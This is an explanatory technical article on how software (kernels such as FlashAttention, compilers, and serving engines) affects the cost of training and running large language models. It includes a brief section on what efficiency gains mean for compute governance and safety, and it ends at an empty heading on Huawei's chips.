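# Software efficiency in training and running large AI models, and why it matters for safety

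## What the software between a model and its chips does

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work a given set of chips does with a given set of programs. A large language model consists of billions of numbers and a procedure for multiplying them, and specialised chips do the multiplying. The software between the model and the chips consists of the model code that researchers write, a compiler, many small programs that run on the chip itself, and a system on top that serves users or runs training. Engineers keep rewriting all of it, which changes what a model costs on the same hardware. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, says that software work alone cut the cost of running one model, GPT-OSS-120B, to a fifth of what it was when the company's Blackwell chips came out.

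### Tokens, parameters and chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are stored in large tables called matrices. To process a token, the model turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another through a series of layers. In each layer, a part called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

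In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. The 32 billion active parameters determine the amount of arithmetic, but all 1 trillion must stay in memory because the next token may need any of the experts (Patel and Singh, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

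*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes an AI chip roughly as a set of cores built for matrix multiplication with a block of fast memory beside them. The two rates that matter most are arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move to and from the memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to *NVIDIA B200*, a data sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's B200 performs up to 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s (2.25 PFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and moves 8 terabytes per second to and from 180 GB of HBM. A much smaller and faster memory sits on the chip itself, next to the cores.

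### One request, from model code to chip

Suppose a user sends Llama 3 70B a 4,000-token document with a question and gets back a 500-token answer. Llama 3 70B is a dense model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. It is old, but its figures are public. Its weights take up 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, so a single B200 can hold them.

Most of the preparation happens before a user sends a request. The model code, usually written in Python, lists the operations in order, such as multiplying by a matrix, applying attention and adding the result back. It does not need to include anything specific to a particular chip. A compiler translates the list into kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation, or a few merged ones, on the chip. The compiler chooses which neighbouring operations to merge so that intermediate results do not have to be written to HBM and read back.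 It also chooses which kernel to use for each operation or merged group.

At the lowest level, the matrices are far too large for the memory on the chip, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. It loads the tiles in turn and may load the same numbers from HBM several times. Larger tiles reduce these repeated loads. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, gives a formula in which doubling the side of a square tile doubles the arithmetic per byte loaded.

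When the request arrives, a program called the serving engine schedules it on the chips. The engine determines which requests run together, in what order, and where each one's data goes in memory. Two common serving engines are vLLM and SGLang.

The model then handles the request in two stages. In prefill, it reads all 4,000 tokens in one parallel pass. For each token, attention produces a key and a value, two lists of numbers that all later tokens will need. The engine stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. Each token requires a full pass through the weights.

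The KV cache grows with the length of the text. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for Llama 3 70B takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and would take 42.9 GB at about 128,000. The larger cache would not fit on a B200 alongside the model's weights.

How much each layer of software matters depends on the job. SemiAnalysis reports that for single questions of fixed length, measured speed largely reflects the chip and its kernels. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps, resend the same text each turn with more added. For agents, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the handling of the KV cache, the scheduler and the arrangement of memory determine whether a system performs well.

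### One training step

Training uses the same sort of model code, compiler and kernels, but a training system replaces the serving engine. In each step, the system feeds in a batch of text, about 4 million tokens for Llama 3 70B. The model predicts every next token in the batch (the forward pass), and a formula scores how far off the predictions were. The backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change that score. Finally, the system adjusts all 70 billion parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score.

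A single B200, running at 40% of its peak, would need more than two centuries to train this model. The training system therefore splits the weights and the text across thousands of chips and schedules when those chips exchange results. It also selects which intermediate results to keep for the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that keeping all of them for a 4-million-token batch would take 84 terabytes, for a model with 64 layers and a list of 8,192 numbers per token. Training systems can save memory by keeping a fraction of these results and recomputing the rest, which takes extra arithmetic.

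### Counting the arithmetic

In a matrix multiplication, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. As a rule of thumb, running a model with N active parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token. That is 140 billion for Llama 3 70B and only 64 billion for Kimi K2.6, although Kimi has fourteen times as many parameters in total.

The backward pass in training costs twice as much as the forward pass, because each matrix now calls for two multiplications. One gives the effect of the matrix's own parameters on the score. The other gives the effect of its inputs, which the layer below needs for its own share of the calculation. So training takes 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, and 6ND for D tokens of training text. Llama 3 70B learned from 15 trillion tokens:

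$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

How long that takes depends on utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own calculations. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates the time for 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips. At 40% utilisation, the run lasts about 44 days, or some 3.75 million steps of roughly a second each. At 20%, the same run would last 88 days. Software strongly affects utilisation, even though the model and its data fix the number of operations, 6ND.

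Both rules leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which grows with the square of the text's length. In training, this work equals all the rest only when the text has about eight times as many tokens as there are numbers in the list representing each token. For a model with lists of about 8,000 numbers, that is roughly 64,000 tokens. The rules work well for shorter texts but underestimate the computation for agents with very long contexts.

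### The roofline model

A count of operations gives the running time only if the data reach the cores fast enough. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to check, originally for ordinary processors. The speed a program can reach is the smaller of the chip's peak arithmetic rate and its bandwidth times the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the program performs per byte it moves. In terms of time:

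$$\text{time} \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{FLOP/s}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right)$$

The formula takes the larger term instead of the sum because a chip can fetch the weights for one layer while it computes another. If fetching and computing did not overlap at all, the estimate would be off by at most a factor of two.

On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula is a slope that rises to a flat roof, hence the name. They meet at the minimum intensity a program needs to keep the cores fully busy. For the B200, that is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ divided by 8 × 10¹², or about 281 operations per byte. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the same 16-bit speed and bandwidth for the newer B300, so the same figure applies. One of the processors that Williams and colleagues studied needed one operation per byte and its successor needed 4.4, so arithmetic speed has since grown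 much faster than memory bandwidth.

During decode for a single user, the chip does two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each 16-bit weight it reads. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so that is one operation per byte. The B200 needs 281 to reach its peak, so it runs at less than 0.4% of that peak, whatever the size of the model. For Llama 3 70B, reading 140 GB of weights at 8 terabytes per second takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds. The user gets at most 57 tokens per second, and doubling the chip's FLOP/s without changing its memory would not raise that limit.

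In prefill, by contrast, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. All 4,000 tokens of the prompt share one reading of the weights, which still takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a quarter of a second. Processing the prompt therefore takes about a quarter of a second, while writing a 500-token answer takes nearly nine seconds.

*Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) measured real systems and found the same split, with arithmetic limiting prefill and bandwidth limiting decode. Very short prompts can be an exception. In the modelling for *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate prefill and decode chips, bandwidth matters more for prompts as short as 64 tokens. This is expected, because 64 tokens supply only about 64 operations per byte.

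The obvious remedy for decode is to serve many users at once, so that they share each reading of the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to one warehouse trip that fills many orders. Erdil's formula for the ideal number of simultaneous requests, in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), gives 281 for a B200 with 16-bit weights. But it assumes that texts are short and that everything fits in memory, and it ignores the KV cache, which users cannot share in the same way because each has a different conversation. With Llama 3 70B on one B200, the weights leave 40 GB free, enough for about 30 users with 4,000 tokens each, and the chip would still run at under a tenth of its peak. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the roofline model misses this problem, in which arithmetic and bandwidth can both go underused because memory capacity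 has run out. Storing the weights in fewer bits or spreading the model over several chips eases the shortage.

Real programs run below the roofline. According to How To Scale Your Model, the B200 and its predecessor, the H100, usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak. Whole systems do worse. Epoch AI built a roofline model for Kimi's predecessor K2.5, which shares its design, and compared it with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips. The model overestimated speed fivefold on average, though by less for the busiest set-ups. To match the data, Epoch AI had to assume that systems get 65% of the peak arithmetic rate and 30% of the bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Better software could recover some of the missing bandwidth but not all of it, because part of the loss is time that chips spend exchanging data with each other.

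FLOP/s alone is therefore a poor guide to what a stock of chips can do. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Where efficiency bears on safety

Efficiency affects who can obtain a dangerous capability. When only a few companies can afford to train or run a model, governments can monitor it by monitoring those companies, and current policy relies on this. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and several governments impose legal duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Efficiency gains weaken some of these rules more than others. A faster kernel makes a training run cheaper but doesn't change the number of operations, 6ND, so a threshold in operations still covers the run.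 A limit on the number of chips becomes less restrictive, because each chip does more. A design with fewer active parameters reduces the number of operations, which can bring a run below the threshold.

Software efficiency also affects how fast a capability spreads. Epoch AI expects efficiency to improve quickly enough that small, cheap models soon match the best current ones. The sooner a capability becomes widely available after it first appears, the less time others have to prepare defences.

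Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of both attacks and safeguards, since both consume tokens. An attacker who has a model try a thousand ways into a computer network pays for each attempt, and a company that has a second model check everything the first one writes pays for those checks. We can't tell from the lower cost alone whether attackers or defenders gain more.

The same savings make capable models accessible to schools, clinics, small firms and countries with few chips of their own. They also let safety researchers without a large company's budget run experiments on models they could not otherwise afford. If demand for computing outruns supply, as Epoch AI thinks likely, efficiency would also keep everyday users from losing the capabilities they already have.

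## Kernels: how attention was made faster

Attention is a good kernel to follow in full because engineers have rewritten it for each recent generation of Nvidia chips without changing its result, apart from rounding. The best-known versions are the four open-source FlashAttention kernels, released between 2022 and 2026.

### What attention computes

In each layer, a model runs attention several times side by side, in units called heads. Within a head, every token has a query besides its key and value, and the kernel compares that query with other tokens' keys. All three are lists of d numbers (usually 64 or 128). For a text of N tokens, these lists form three matrices, Q, K and V, with one row per token. Attention computes

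$$S = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

Each entry of S is a score for how much one token matters to another. Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row, then divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output for a token is the weighted average of the values. In a language model, a token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

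The score matrix S has N² entries. At 8,192 tokens that is 67 million per head, or 134 MB in 16-bit numbers. With d = 128, the matrices Q, K, V and O take only about 2 MB each.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the plain way to run this in three steps. The first multiplies Q by K and writes the result, S, to HBM. The second reads S back, applies softmax and writes the result, P. The third reads P and multiplies it by V. S and P are 134 MB each, and writing and reading both takes a B200 about 67 microseconds. The two multiplications need 34 billion operations, which take 15 microseconds at the chip's peak speed. In roofline terms, plain attention does about 63 operations per byte, but the B200 needs 281 to keep its cores busy, so they are idle more than three-quarters of the time.

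Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which cuts the number of operations. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these methods ran no faster in practice because they did not account for memory traffic.

Merging the three steps into one kernel would keep S out of HBM, but S is far too big for the memory on the chip. Dao and colleagues used Nvidia's A100, which has 108 processors with 192 KB of fast memory each. Softmax also makes it hard to process S in pieces, because no weight in a row is final until the kernel has the total for the whole row.

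### Softmax in pieces

Programs can't safely compute softmax as defined, because e raised to a large score overflows the number format, so they first subtract the row's largest score from every score. This divides the top and bottom of each fraction by the same amount, so the weights don't change. But the program has to read the row three times, once for the maximum, once for the sum and once for the weights.

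Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, merged the first two readings. Their program keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and whenever it meets a larger score it rescales the sum to fit the new maximum. FlashAttention does this for blocks of scores and rescales the unfinished output in the same way. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, gives the simplest form. For one row, let m, ℓ and o be the maximum, sum and output so far. A new block with scores s and values v then gives

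$$\begin{aligned} m' &= \max(m, \max_j s_j) \\ \ell' &= e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'} \\ o' &= e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j \end{aligned}$$

After the last block, the kernel divides o by ℓ.

For example, a row might have the scores 1, 3, 4 and 2 for four tokens whose values are 8, 4, 3 and 6. Each value here is a single number instead of a list of 128. The example uses powers of 2 instead of powers of e to keep the fractions simpler. Real kernels also use powers of 2, after multiplying the scores by a constant.

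If the kernel has the whole row at once, the maximum is 4 and the weights before division are 1/8, 1/2, 1 and 1/4, which add up to 1.875. The weighted values add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 7.5. The output is 7.5 / 1.875 = 4.

In two blocks of two scores, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Maximum m | Sum ℓ | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (scores 1 and 3) | 3 | 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 | 8/4 + 4 = 6 |
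| Rescale by 2³⁻⁴ = 1/2 | 4 | 0.625 | 3 |
| Add block 2 (scores 4 and 2) | 4 | 0.625 + 1 + 1/4 = 1.875 | 3 + 3 + 6/4 = 7.5 |

The final division again gives exactly 4. In the first block, each score s had the weight 2^(s−3). Multiplying that by 2^(3−4) gives 2^(s−4), the weight it would have had if the kernel had used the true maximum from the start. Milakov and Gimelshein prove by induction that the running maximum and sum are correct for a row of any length.

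### Tiling and recomputation

The kernel can now work through S one tile at a time without ever storing the whole matrix. It loads a block of queries and keeps it on the chip. Then it loads the keys and values block by block, computes a tile of scores, updates m, ℓ and o for each row, and discards the tile. Only the finished output goes to HBM. (The first FlashAttention looped the other way round. It held a block of keys and values and cycled through the queries, so it had to write unfinished outputs to HBM and read them back.)

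Dao and colleagues show that HBM traffic grows as Nd + N² in the plain version and as N²d²/M in FlashAttention, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. For typical sizes, FlashAttention has up to nine times less traffic. They also prove that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's rate of growth for every size of on-chip memory.

In training, the backward pass needs the attention weights P again. The plain version stores P during the forward pass, at 134 MB per head, while FlashAttention discards P and recomputes it. In FlashAttention-2, the forward pass saves one number for each row, L = m + log ℓ, so 8,192 numbers replace 67 million. The backward pass reloads blocks of Q and K, recomputes the scores S, and gets P directly as e^(S−L). Recomputing the scores raises the number of matrix multiplications in the backward pass from four to five.

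This extra arithmetic takes less time than the memory traffic it replaces. Dao and colleagues timed both passes of attention for GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, on texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention did 13% more operations than the plain version, but it moved 4.4 GB to and from HBM instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

The memory needed also grows only in proportion to the length of the text. At 65,536 tokens, a plain score matrix would take 8.6 GB for every head. A faster kernel can change what a model is able to do. FlashAttention let Dao and colleagues train on much longer inputs, and their model was the first Transformer (the design behind today's language models) to beat chance on Path-X, a test with inputs of 16,384 tokens.

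### From the A100 to the H100

The first FlashAttention reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak speed, while a well-written matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. Part of the cause was the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second inside matrix multiplications and 19.5 trillion outside them, so one operation outside takes as long as 16 inside. FlashAttention-2 reduced the outside work, for example by dividing by ℓ once at the end instead of after every block. It also split a single long text across many processors, which keeps them all busy even when a batch contains few texts. It ran about twice as fast as the first version, at 50–73% of the A100's peak.

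On the next chip, the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the chip's limit. The H100 has separate units for loading data, multiplying matrices and other arithmetic, and they can all run at once, but FlashAttention-2 made little use of this. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gave some threads only loading to do and others only computing. It also staggered two groups of computing threads, so that one group did its softmax while the other used the tensor cores (the matrix-multiplication units). In one test, this "pingpong" schedule raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s). The finished kernel peaked at 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of the chip's limit.

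Shah and colleagues also identified exponentials as the next bottleneck. Attention with a head dimension of 128 needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential, but the H100 computes exponentials 256 times more slowly than matrix operations. The exponentials therefore took half as long as the matrix multiplication.

### FlashAttention-4

The tensor cores in Nvidia's B200 run at 2.25 PFLOP/s, up from 1 PFLOP/s in the H100. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) analyzes the effect on attention. In each clock cycle, one of the B200's 148 processors can do 8,192 matrix operations, up from 4,096 on the H100. But it still computes only 16 exponentials, and its shared memory (the fast memory inside each processor) still delivers only 128 bytes.

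For a tile of 128 by 128 scores, Zadouri and colleagues' method gives these times in the forward pass, in clock cycles per processor:

| Chip | Matrix multiplication | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B300 | 1,024 | 512 |

On the B200, the multiplications and the exponentials take equally long, so a kernel that did them in turn could use at most half of the tensor cores' speed. Even with perfect overlap, any delay in the exponentials would hold up the multiplications. FlashAttention-4 addresses this in three ways.

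FlashAttention-4's pipeline extends the schedule of FlashAttention-3. Each processor handles two tiles of 128 queries, and the tensor cores multiply for one tile while ordinary threads do the softmax for the other. The two softmax groups take turns computing exponentials so that they don't compete for the same unit. On the B200, the tensor cores also write their results into a new dedicated memory, so threads can start a multiplication and do other work while it runs. This lets a separate group of threads rescale the output while the softmax groups keep working. The second multiplication starts once three-quarters of a tile's weights are ready.

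FlashAttention-4 also computes some exponentials without the exponential unit. It splits the power into a whole number and a fraction, so that 2^(−1.5), for example, becomes 2^(−2) × 2^0.5. The whole-number part is cheap, because a chip stores a number's power of 2 in its own group of bits and can simply add to it. For the fraction f, the kernel uses a polynomial, whose coefficients appear in the accompanying blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*:

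$$2^{f} \approx 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f^2 + 0.0771f^3$$

At f = 0.5, this gives 1.4141, and the true value is 1.4142. The chip's general arithmetic units, which would otherwise be partly idle, do the calculation. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the exponential unit, but still under 0.01%. Rounding the weights to 16 bits then adds an error of up to 0.39% with either method, so the two end up almost equally accurate. The kernel uses the polynomial for only 10–25% of the scores, because it takes up extra space in the registers, the small stores where threads keep the numbers they are working on. At 25%, the exponential unit's time per tile would fall from 1,024 cycles to 768.

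Third, FlashAttention-4 skips most of the rescaling. It rescales only when the running maximum has risen by more than 8, which corresponds to a factor of 2⁸, or 256. In the worked example the maximum rose by 1, from 3 to 4, so the kernel would keep using 3. The second block's weights would be 2 and 1/2, the sum 3.75 and the output 15, so the result would still be 15 / 3.75 = 4. The sum and the output are both too large by the same factor, which the threshold keeps within range and the final division cancels.

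The bottleneck in the backward pass is instead shared memory. Moving data through it takes 3,328 cycles per tile on the B200, while the five matrix multiplications take 2,560. FlashAttention-4 reduces this data movement with a new feature of the chip, which lets two thread blocks (groups of threads on separate processors) carry out one matrix multiplication together. Each block loads half of the second matrix instead of all of it. This cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, 5% more than the multiplications take. That total includes 384 cycles for the two blocks to swap part of an intermediate result. The pairing also halves how often processors add their partial gradients to a common total in HBM. The order of those additions can vary between runs, so the kernel has a slower mode that keeps the order the same.

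Masking also makes the work uneven, since tokens near the end of a text have far more keys to process than tokens near the start. If the longest jobs run last, most processors sit idle while a few finish. FlashAttention-4 starts with the longest jobs, which raised speed by 4–8% in tests with standard attention heads on an H200, a chip of the H100's generation.

### How much faster it is

Zadouri and colleagues measured up to 1,613 TFLOP/s for their attention kernel on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, or 71% of the chip's peak. In the forward pass, the kernel was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's own kernel library. It was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language that makes kernels easier to write.

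The 71% is a best case, reached on long texts. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a rerun of FlashAttention-4 on a B200. The kernel reached 1,583 TFLOP/s on unmasked texts of 32,768 tokens, but 720 TFLOP/s, about a third of the chip's peak, on masked texts of 1,024 tokens.

FlashAttention-4's lead over cuDNN was brief. Zadouri and colleagues worked with Nvidia's engineers to add their techniques to cuDNN, and they report that newer versions run at a similar speed. Stashuk and colleagues also found similar speeds in a separate comparison on unmasked texts. FlashAttention-4 averaged 988 TFLOP/s in the forward pass and cuDNN averaged 960, though the two ran on different B200s.

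A faster attention kernel also speeds up only part of the model. When a large model is trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, attention's comparisons between tokens make up roughly a ninth of the arithmetic. If every part of the model initially runs at the same rate, making attention 1.3 times as fast saves less than 3% of the total time. At 64,000 tokens, the comparisons make up about half of the arithmetic, and the saving is nearly 12%. Memory bandwidth limits decode, which gains less from these techniques because each new token adds only one row of scores per head.

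### A moving bottleneck

Each version of FlashAttention addressed a different limit. The first reduced HBM traffic, the second cut work outside the matrix multiplications, and the third reduced the time the chip's units spent waiting for one another. The fourth worked around limits on exponentials and shared memory, which mattered less until the tensor cores got faster. A kernel tuned for one chip can therefore waste much of the next one's capacity, as FlashAttention-2 did on the H100. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200 at all, because Nvidia replaced the matrix instructions it depends on.

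Nvidia has since responded in hardware. The B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so the polynomial helps less there. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, doubles the tensor cores' output per clock cycle again. It also computes exponentials at twice the rate of the original Blackwell chips for 32-bit numbers and four times the rate for 16-bit ones. Kernels that keep to 32-bit exponentials may therefore hit the same bottleneck again.

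On the B200, there may be little left to gain without giving up some precision. For some unmasked attention, Stashuk and colleagues replace the running maximum with a fixed constant, which removes the rescaling. Any constant gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the exponentials of scores far from it can overflow or round to zero. With this and other changes, their kernels were 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases, though the masked forward pass, which language models use, was 1.5% slower. The largest relative error in one of the gradients also rose from 0.24% to 1.5%. In an unmasked forward pass, the tensor cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so at a fixed clock speed it could gain at most another 3.7% in speed.

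These techniques spread quickly because most people get their kernels from a shared library. The first FlashAttention-4 code came out eight months before the blog post, and by then cuDNN had caught up. *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* describes how the techniques also spread through PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for writing models. PyTorch's FlexAttention tool lets researchers define their own variants of attention in a few lines of Python. Its older Triton kernels had fallen to about 60% of FlashAttention-3's speed on H100-generation chips. Researchers can now switch to FlashAttention-4 by changing one setting, which makes their variants 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast when arithmetic limits their speed.

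Once its inventors publish it, a better attention kernel gives them an advantage of months, and a company with no kernel engineers can get the same gain by updating its software. A company that kept its kernels secret could stay ahead for longer, until others found the same techniques. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says that finding them still takes expert teams months for each new chip design, although the paper's AI coding agent has already written kernels that average 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4.

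## Compilers, and moving a model to another maker's chips

Expert teams write attention kernels by hand, but a model contains many other operations, and new models add more. Compilers can generate many of the remaining kernels. They also affect how easily a model moves to another maker's chips, because the Python code carries over almost unchanged but every kernel beneath it needs a counterpart on the new chip.

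### From a line of Python to a kernel

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight matrix, doubles every number in the result, adds 1 and sets negative numbers to zero. Without a compiler, PyTorch runs a separate kernel for each of these four operations.

A compiler first captures the graph, a record of the operations and which results feed into which. It does this by analysing the Python code or running it once with placeholder data. Capture is difficult when the next step depends on the values being computed, as in "if the largest value is above 10, do this instead". The captured graph can be the same for every chip, but the later stages of compilation depend on the hardware.

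Next, the compiler fuses operations. The last three steps in the example are element-wise, meaning that each output number depends on only one number in the array. With 4,000 tokens and 28,672 numbers per token (the width of Llama 3 70B's feed-forward layers), the array takes up 229 MB in 16-bit numbers. On a B200, the roofline gives these times for the three steps:

| Version | Reads of the array | Writes | HBM traffic | Time |
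|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate kernels | 3 | 3 | 1,376 MB | 172 microseconds |
| One fused kernel | 1 | 1 | 459 MB | 57 microseconds |

The fused kernel loads a number such as −3 into a register, where it doubles it to −6, adds 1 to get −5 and sets the result to 0. It writes only the 0 back to HBM. Both versions do the same arithmetic, which takes far less time than the memory traffic. The compiler can also apply the three steps to each tile of the matrix multiplication before that tile leaves the chip. The multiplication has to write its result anyway, so the three steps add no HBM traffic.

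Softmax is harder to fuse. FlashAttention did it with a different algorithm, which a compiler that only merges neighbouring steps would not find, so engineers still write many fusions by hand. For example, in LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, SGLang's developers describe fusing the five stages that compress the new model's KV cache, which cut the trips to HBM from five to two. On an H200, the fused version could run more than ten times as fast as a plain PyTorch version.

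The compiler then chooses tile sizes and memory layouts. If it cuts the example's output into tiles of 128 by 256 numbers, there are 3,584 tiles for the B200's 148 processors. With each processor handling one tile at a time, the work takes 24 full rounds and a last round in which 116 processors are idle. Tiles of 128 by 128 leave fewer processors idle in the last round, but they load a third more data for the same arithmetic. The layout is the order in which an array is stored in memory, and it works best when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses. Sometimes an array also needs padding. FlashMLA, an attention kernel from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, requires a multiple of 128 heads on Blackwell chips, so SGLang fills up the array and discards the extra output.

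The compiler then generates instructions for the particular chip. It may produce several versions with different tile sizes, time them on the hardware and keep the fastest. That result holds only for one chip and one set of array sizes, so recompiling when sizes change can take a lot of time. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how SGLang's developers stopped it from compiling a new kernel for almost every length of text. In one test with 384 simultaneous sessions, this raised output by 27% without making any kernel faster.

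### From automatic to hand-controlled

Programmers can leave all of these stages to a compiler or make most of the choices themselves. The five tools below are listed from most automatic to most manual.

| Tool | What the programmer writes | What the compiler decides | What the programmer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile | Ordinary PyTorch code and one extra line | Fusion, tiles, layouts and kernels | Control over kernels, and some fusion where the compiler can't follow the Python code |
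| XLA | A whole model as a graph, usually through JAX or PyTorch | Much the same | Control over kernels, and flexibility, since new array sizes usually mean compiling again |
| Triton | A kernel for one tile | Threads, layouts and use of on-chip memory | Fine control over the chip's separate units |
| TileLang | A kernel for one tile, with the memory that holds each piece | Threads and detailed layouts | Some of Triton's simplicity, and some of the control in CuTe-DSL |
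| CuTe-DSL | Threads, layouts and data movement | Mostly the translation into instructions | Development time, and any chip not made by Nvidia |

Google's XLA compiler generates code for Google's TPUs and for other chips. On Nvidia and AMD chips, torch.compile produces much of its code in Triton. FlashAttention-4 uses CuTe-DSL, and its speed advantage over a Triton version suggests how much programmers can gain from manual control on a new chip. Triton and TileLang can both generate code for Nvidia and AMD chips, but the same source code may run much more slowly on one maker's chips than on the other's because the best tile sizes and order of work differ.

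TileRT, from the developers of TileLang, takes fusion to its limit by compiling a model's entire decode stage into a single kernel that runs continuously. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that it reached 340 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5 on eight B200s. The best previous result was 181 tokens per second, on a rack of 72 newer chips. But TileRT serves only one request at a time, and a change to a model's attention or its choice of experts invalidates much of the compiled schedule. In August 2026 it supported only a few models, including GLM-5.1, which was already a generation old.

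### The launch of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In late April 2026, DeepSeek released V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It was a hard test of portability because several of its parts were new, and engineers had to provide kernels for them on each type of chip. Its attention compresses the KV cache and, in some layers, looks up only selected entries. A mechanism called mHC replaces the usual path that carries results from layer to layer, and the experts' weights use 4-bit numbers.

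Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked the results for SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. On Nvidia's chips, vLLM and SGLang ran the model from release, and most of the published set-ups worked without major trouble. A fault in one kernel kept Nvidia's own serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, from doing the same. Nvidia's advantage on launch day therefore came from the shared open-source engines, whose contributors had prepared for its chips first.

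On AMD's MI355X, the only working set-up gave each user 1 to 2 tokens per second, well below reading speed. It couldn't use the 4-bit weights, so the testers ran an 8-bit version. Where AMD had no kernel for an operation, the software fell back on plain PyTorch code. AMD's own engine, ATOM, was somewhat faster but could serve only one user at a time. LMSYS nevertheless listed AMD among the supported hardware on launch day, so a listing like this is little evidence of speed.

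AMD's engineers then replaced the fallback code piece by piece. The first update brought the largest proportional gain. A few days later, they got the 4-bit weights working and moved attention from PyTorch code to TileLang kernels. New kernels for mHC, which runs in every layer, took the MI355X past Nvidia's older H200 for the first time, at lower speeds per user. On 19 May they rewrote attention again, this time in Triton, and removed the remaining fallbacks. Throughput on the same chips rose more than 100-fold in about a month.

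The 100-fold figure is so large mostly because the starting point was slow, and part of the gain came from the move from 8-bit to 4-bit weights. The June comparison with Nvidia is more informative, but disputed. Shan and colleagues placed the MI355X behind the B200 and B300. AMD (2026) replied that with ATOM the MI355X matched or beat both at most speeds per user, in results that the benchmark had not yet accepted. Shan and colleagues pointed out that no customers were running ATOM in production. An operator using AMD's version of vLLM, which lagged far behind Nvidia's, would not have got that performance.

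Other models also started poorly and improved quickly. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that throughput for Kimi K2.5 rose 7.7-fold in 25 days. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that by September, MiniMax M3, another Chinese open-weight model, had reached 3.14 times its launch-day throughput on the MI355X.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

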